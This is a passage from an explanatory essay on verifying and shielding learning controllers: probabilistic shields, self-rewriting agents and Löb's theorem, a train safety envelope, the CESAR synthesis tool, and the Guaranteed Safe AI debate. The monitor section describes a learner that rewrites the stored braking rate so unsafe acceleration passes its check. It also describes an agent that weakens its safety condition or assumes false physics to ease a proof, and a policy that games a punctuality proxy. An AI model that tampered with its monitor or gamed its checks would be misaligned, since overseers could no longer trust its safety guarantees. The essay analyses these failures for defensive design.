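*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) keeps the shield more independent of the policy. Its agent learns a task policy for earning reward and a backup policy solely for staying safe. The shield permits an action from the task policy if the backup policy could take over afterwards with a sufficiently small risk of failure. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. The risks permitted at each step (ε₀, ε₁, ε₂, …) add up to at most ε.

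Goodall and Belardinelli prove a safety theorem for any task policy, but their bound on the risk is slightly too low. Suppose ε is 10% and an episode has two steps with a limit of 5% each. In the first step, every action carries a 9% risk, so the shield blocks the task policy's action, but the backup policy's action is just as risky. In the second step, the backup policy's action would carry no risk, but the shield allows the task policy's action because its 4% risk is under the limit. The episode fails with probability 1 − 0.91 × 0.96, or about 12.6%, even though all the theorem's conditions hold.

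The proof adds up the limits for each step but doesn't properly count the backup policy's own risk. Including this risk raises the limit to 2ε. To keep the limit at ε, a designer can subtract the backup policy's initial risk from the budget before dividing the rest among the steps.

The larger difficulty is that the backup policy is itself learned. On a train, the shield might permit an acceleration because the backup network would brake in time. If the next update makes that network brake a second later, the earlier decision was unsafe. The theorem assumes a fixed backup policy and a correct estimate of its risk, and updating the backup policy violates the first assumption. A backup that applies full braking by a fixed formula doesn't have this problem.

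How soon the guarantee applies depends on what the designer knows:

- **Exact version.** The designer knows all transition probabilities, and the shield can work from the first step.
- **Model-based version.** The program estimates the probabilities, and the guarantee requires a minimum number of visits to every state-action pair. The number grows with (H/ε′)² × |S|, where H is the number of steps the check looks ahead, ε′ the permitted error and |S| the number of states. With H = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and 100 states, this product is already 100 million.
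- **Model-free version.** The program learns the risk directly, and the guarantee applies only once learning has converged.

In the last two versions, the agent therefore has to gather much of its experience before the guarantee applies. For the model-based version, this includes trying dangerous actions many times. Both tested versions usually met the required safety level in experiments on small tasks. The method may therefore be useful in a simulator or where failures do little harm, but it is much less suitable for an agent that learns on a real train.

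### Agents that rewrite their own code

In all the updates so far, an engineer or a learning algorithm changes certain stored numbers. A more general agent could rewrite any part of its program. Schmidhuber proposed a design for such an agent in *Gödel Machines*. Its initial program contains axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself and a goal in the form of a utility function. The program also contains a proof searcher, which looks for a proof that some rewrite would be useful according to this goal. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite.

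The rewrite may also affect the proof searcher. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) contrasts this with earlier methods in which the searcher was fixed. According to *2006* (2007), an overview of AI history, even a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher can be optimal for the given goal. The proofs concern utility, so they protect safety only as far as the utility function and axioms describe it.

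A version of this agent designed for safety would accept a new program only after proving it safe. This is hard if the new program will also act on proofs, because the agent has to trust conclusions that the program hasn't reached yet. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem and traced it to Löb's theorem, which concerns formal theories that can express arithmetic and statements about their own proofs. If such a theory proves that a particular statement is true if it has a proof in the theory, then the theory also proves the statement itself.

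Suppose an agent takes only actions that its theory proves safe, and one possible action is handing over to a successor that follows the same rule. The natural argument for the handover is that the successor's actions will be safe because the theory will have proved them safe, and whatever the theory proves is true. But if the theory could prove, for each statement, that the statement is true if provable, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every statement, including false ones. The agent can approve a successor that relies on a weaker theory, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

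The train's monitor doesn't have this problem because it evaluates a formula that people verified beforehand with a separate prover. It doesn't analyze the policy's reasoning, even if the next policy is a program that searches for proofs.

The safety envelope works only as long as the agent can't change the monitor. Suppose the learner changes the braking rate B in the monitor's memory from 2 to 4. At x = 0 and 18 metres per second, the test for acceleration then computes a stopping point of 63.6 metres and passes, but the true stopping point is 108.75 metres. The model doesn't describe this change, because the train's envelope contains actions for braking and accelerating but none for editing memory. The same problem arises if the agent can alter the clock, the sensor drivers or the connection to the brakes.

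The premise that the envelope stays fixed is stricter than necessary, because an agent could still help improve its envelope if a checker outside its control decides which changes to accept. For example, the agent might propose an envelope that allows a continuous range of accelerations instead of two, together with a proof. The checker could examine this proof step by step without trusting the agent or proving anything about its own reliability. The new envelope would be as safe as the old one if the plant and the safety condition stayed the same, some action was always available, and the train's current state satisfied the new invariant.

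However, the checker must not let the agent choose the plant model or the safety condition. If the agent assumed that the train brakes at 10 metres per second squared, it could correctly derive a much wider envelope from that assumption, but the train would overrun because it cannot brake that hard. The agent could also make the proof easier by weakening the safety condition.

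## What the safety formula leaves out

A safety condition can be too weak even if nobody tampers with it. The train's condition, x ≤ e, requires only that the train stay within its movement authority. A train that never leaves the station satisfies it, and so does one that alternates between full power and full braking all the way. If a fire breaks out on board in a tunnel, the condition does not distinguish between stopping there and driving out.

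Policy updates make such gaps more important. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) warns that a measurable proxy for what people want can match it in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimises for the proxy. If the operator rewards punctuality, the first policies may happen to drive smoothly, but a later one could save ten seconds per journey by accelerating and braking harshly. The monitor permits both styles because neither takes the train past its limit.

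### Safety without progress

If the designer deletes acceleration from the envelope and leaves only `ctrl ≡ a := −B`, the safety formula is still valid, because braking never moves the stopping point. The separate proof that some action is always available also succeeds, yet a stationary train can never move. Removing actions from a controller removes runs, and a box formula that holds for all the original runs also holds for those that remain.

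A diamond formula can detect this fault. With A = 1, B = 2, T = 1 and e = 100 as before, the designer could try to prove

`Inv ∧ v ≥ 0 → ⟨(ctrl; plant)*⟩ x ≥ 99`

This means that from every state in the invariant, at least one run brings the train within a metre of the end. The formula is false if braking is the only action, since a train standing at x = 0 stays there. It is true if the train can also accelerate, because the train can brake to a standstill, and from rest the test for acceleration is x + 0.75 ≤ 100. Accelerating for one second and then braking to a stop moves the train 0.75 metres, and it can repeat this until it has passed 99 metres.

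The existence of one successful run is a weak guarantee, because that run may depend on luck. If the model let the engine's power vary, the formula could be true only because of runs in which the engine delivers full power. A stronger guarantee would leave some choices to the controller and the rest to the environment, and require that the controller can reach the goal whatever the environment does. Differential game logic, an extension of dL, can express this. Even then, the formula shows only that some controller could make progress. The learner may still stay put, much as the cruise-control agents fell behind even though their envelope permitted them to follow.

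A deadline can turn progress into a safety condition. If c is a clock that starts at zero, the designer could define safe as

`x ≤ e ∧ (c ≤ 60 ∨ x ≥ 99)`

A train that is still short of 99 metres after 60 seconds violates this condition at a definite moment, so a box formula can rule it out. But braking is then no longer permitted in every state, because a train that is short of time has to accelerate. The designer loses braking as a simple fallback, and the envelope may forbid the train to stop even if a tree falls across the line. For a train, it is probably better to leave punctuality to the reward, where a failure only makes the train late.

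### The cost of caution

An envelope also restricts policies that would have driven well. With 100 metres left, the train may accelerate at speeds up to about 17.1 metres per second if the designer assumes a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared. The limit drops to 14.9 for a rate of 1.5 and to 12.2 for a rate of 1. Training cannot recover the lost speed, because the envelope prevents the learner from trying faster journeys. An operator who needs the trains to run on time might be tempted to relax the test by hand, which would invalidate the proof.

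Widening an envelope safely takes skill. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) observe in *CESAR* that engineers are good at listing a system's possible actions and describing its physics, but that working out exactly when each action is safe is much harder, and most first designs fail verification. Their program, also called CESAR, finds these safety conditions automatically.

### Filling in the blanks

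The engineer gives CESAR a model with gaps. For the train, the first two lines would be

```
init   ≡  A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ ___
ctrl   ≡  (?___; a := A) ∪ (?___; a := −B)
```

The plant and the safety condition are complete. CESAR has to find an invariant for the first gap and a test for each action.

The program can always write "false" in the first gap, but this solution is useless. No state then satisfies init, so the safety formula is valid because it covers no states. Kabra and colleagues therefore prefer solutions with larger invariants and, when two invariants are equal, the solution with more permissive tests.

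They define the best solution through a game. One player stands for the controller and picks an action in each round. The opponent decides how long the plant runs and when the game ends. The controller wins if the system is safe at the end. The largest possible invariant is the set of states from which the controller can always win:

`I  =  [((a := A ∩ a := −B); plant)*] safe`

The symbol ∩ marks a choice the controller makes, while the ordinary choice symbol, ∪, marks one the opponent makes. Once the program has the invariant I, the test for acceleration is `[a := A; plant] I`, which means that one round of acceleration always ends inside I.

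An onboard computer can't solve a game at every decision, so CESAR has to turn these definitions into arithmetic, which means removing the loop. The program first makes the game harder for the controller by requiring it to pick one action and keep it forever. Any state from which the controller still wins also belongs to the original invariant, so this step can make the envelope narrower but never unsafe. Many rounds of braking have the same effect as one long stretch of braking, so the loop is no longer needed. The remaining arithmetic concerns the stopping distance and gives the invariant and tests from the earlier sections, except that the train must now stop before e instead of at e.

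A single action is not always enough. In another of their examples, a robot moves at constant speed V through a corridor with a corner and can go only left or down. It has to go left along the upper arm and then turn down, because there is a dead end beyond the corner. CESAR therefore also considers controllers that switch actions a limited number of times. One switch is enough here, but the upper arm is safe only if VT, the distance the robot travels between decisions, is less than the width of the corridor, a condition that is easy to overlook. If the corridor is 2 metres wide and the robot decides once a second, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second always gets a chance to turn. At 3 metres per second, it may pass the opening between two decisions.

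Kabra and colleagues tested CESAR on eight problems, including the train, the corridor, a parachutist and a power station. It took between 14 and 49 seconds per problem on a laptop. KeYmaera X then verified that all eight envelopes were safe. Six were also optimal, although the researchers tested optimality by hand. For the other two, CESAR had to approximate because it could not solve the equations of motion exactly.

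These problems are small, and the computation needed for the underlying algebra rises steeply with the size of the formulas. One of the eight took 26 seconds when the program simplified its formulas along the way, but was still running after 20 minutes without that simplification. CESAR can also miss states that are safe only if the controller keeps switching forever, as with a car moving at constant speed on a circular track.

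The engineer still writes the model of the plant, the list of actions and the safety condition. A mistake in the safety condition may become more serious with the widest envelope, which permits as much as the condition allows, including dangerous behavior the condition fails to rule out.

### Less programming for finite models

Much of the effort in using shields computed from finite models used to go into connecting the solver to the learning software. Tempest, the solver that Pranger and Könighofer develop, produced a table of permitted actions, and users had to read it and write their own code to make the connection. The new Python library, TempestPy, handles both steps. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a limit on risk, and the library wraps the training environment so that the agent can choose only permitted actions.

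A separate package by the same researchers, MiniGridSafe, writes the model automatically, but only for its own grid worlds. For any other environment, the user has to write the model in a specialised modelling language and supply a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. The guarantee depends on this function too, because if it places a robot in the wrong cell, the shield looks up the wrong list of actions. Pranger and Könighofer do not measure how much work TempestPy saves. The solver stores every state individually, which restricts it to small models.

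### Beyond trains and tanks

A train is a favourable case because instruments can measure its position and speed, and a single inequality describes the harm. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the same kind of design to AI systems in general, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It needs a world model (corresponding to the plant), a safety specification (corresponding to the condition "safe"), and a verifier that must approve every output before it takes effect. The verifier may supply either a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

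The approach does not depend on how developers built the AI system, so, like the envelope, it is independent of the policy. Dalrymple and colleagues give two reasons why this matters. A world model may be much simpler than a good policy, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. Developers can also reuse a specification and a verification method for many systems, whereas they have to repeat thorough testing for each new one.

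The following table compares the train with three of their examples.

| Task | What the model has to describe | What the specification has to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a train | Position, speed and brakes | Passing the end of the authority |
| Translating a program into another language | Possible inputs and an attacker's abilities | Changes in what the program does, and listed kinds of security flaw |
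| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | How molecular structure relates to disease | Sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin |
| Stabilising the climate | The climate's response to interventions | Damage to the climate or the ecosystem |

The program translator is similar to the train example, since its specification describes how code should behave. The last two tasks require scientific knowledge that is still incomplete.

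Harm from a chatbot's advice is harder still to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that whether a piece of advice harms someone may depend on many facts, so the world model would have to be very detailed. A rule against advice the system believes is harmful would avoid this problem, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A program could learn the specification from human judgements, but even unlimited data of this kind would usually fit several different specifications.

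### The dispute over guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the effort is necessary because tests cannot give enough confidence in a powerful system. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. An adversary may always be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

The sceptics mostly accept that tests have limits, but doubt that proofs can replace tests. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used library for randomised software tests, raises several objections in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He values formal verification as one method among several, but objects to exaggerated claims about it.

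One of his objections is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than any verification tool can handle. This is a strong argument against trying to prove a large network safe, but it does not apply to an envelope.

His more serious objection is that even with a proof relative to a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly which dangers are plausible. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. The train example supports this reply up to a point. Because the braking rate B is written down, an engineer can measure it, and a monitor can check it during the journey. Many assumptions in a model of society or the human body have no comparable measurement.

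Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that the verifier can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is correct, but small risks add up, as they do under a probabilistic shield. With ε = 0.1%, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is only about 37%.

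They also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be able to predict the world well. This argument is insufficient because the system only has to predict the outcome of one plan, while a safety proof has to cover every permitted action. The system's knowledge might also be stored in a network that nobody can interpret, where a proof cannot use it.

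The two sides seem furthest apart on human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model people nondeterministically, by listing everything they might do without saying how likely it is. The train's plant treats the time between decisions the same way. In early 2025 Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, defended the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A commenter on her post asked how anyone would build such a model of human psychology, and what share of economically valuable work would remain if AI systems did only tasks with verifiable results.

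A model that allows a reader to react to a message in any way at all certainly covers how real readers react. But almost any message could provoke a harmful reaction, so the only chatbot that passes verification under this model is one that never answers, like the train that never moves. A useful model has to exclude some reactions, and somebody has to justify excluding them.

Another comment on Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that such models can be both sound and useful. It supports monitoring AI systems while they run, but says monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That last point is mistaken, because the train's guarantee depends on the brakes behaving as assumed, and the model monitor checks whether they do. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend runtime checks on the world model, with a backup system that can bring the AI system to a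 safe state, so they and the commenter disagree less about practice than the word "risible" suggests.

A third participant in the discussion considers most of the programme immature but sees promise in software security. That seems a reasonable place to begin, because engineers can often specify software precisely and don't have to model physical conditions such as weather or wet leaves. A proof about the software would still not cover hardware failures or attackers with physical access.

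Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that developers can avoid the problem by building only "tool AI", which answers questions and takes no actions. Someone can repeatedly ask the tool for the best next action and send each answer to a robot. A filter on the robot's motors would still catch a forbidden action, but one that only checked whether the tool's answers were harmless as text might not.

DNA synthesis shows how much the difficulty of verification depends on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A synthesis machine could instead accept only sequences from a list that a biosafety board has approved. Its specification would then be a simple comparison, which engineers could realistically verify, although someone would still have to inspect each machine to confirm that it matched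 the verified design. The board would make the biological judgement, so it could still make mistakes, and it would slow research on new sequences. But it could review the list before any machine used it, and the list would stay the same however often developers updated the AI system that sends the orders.
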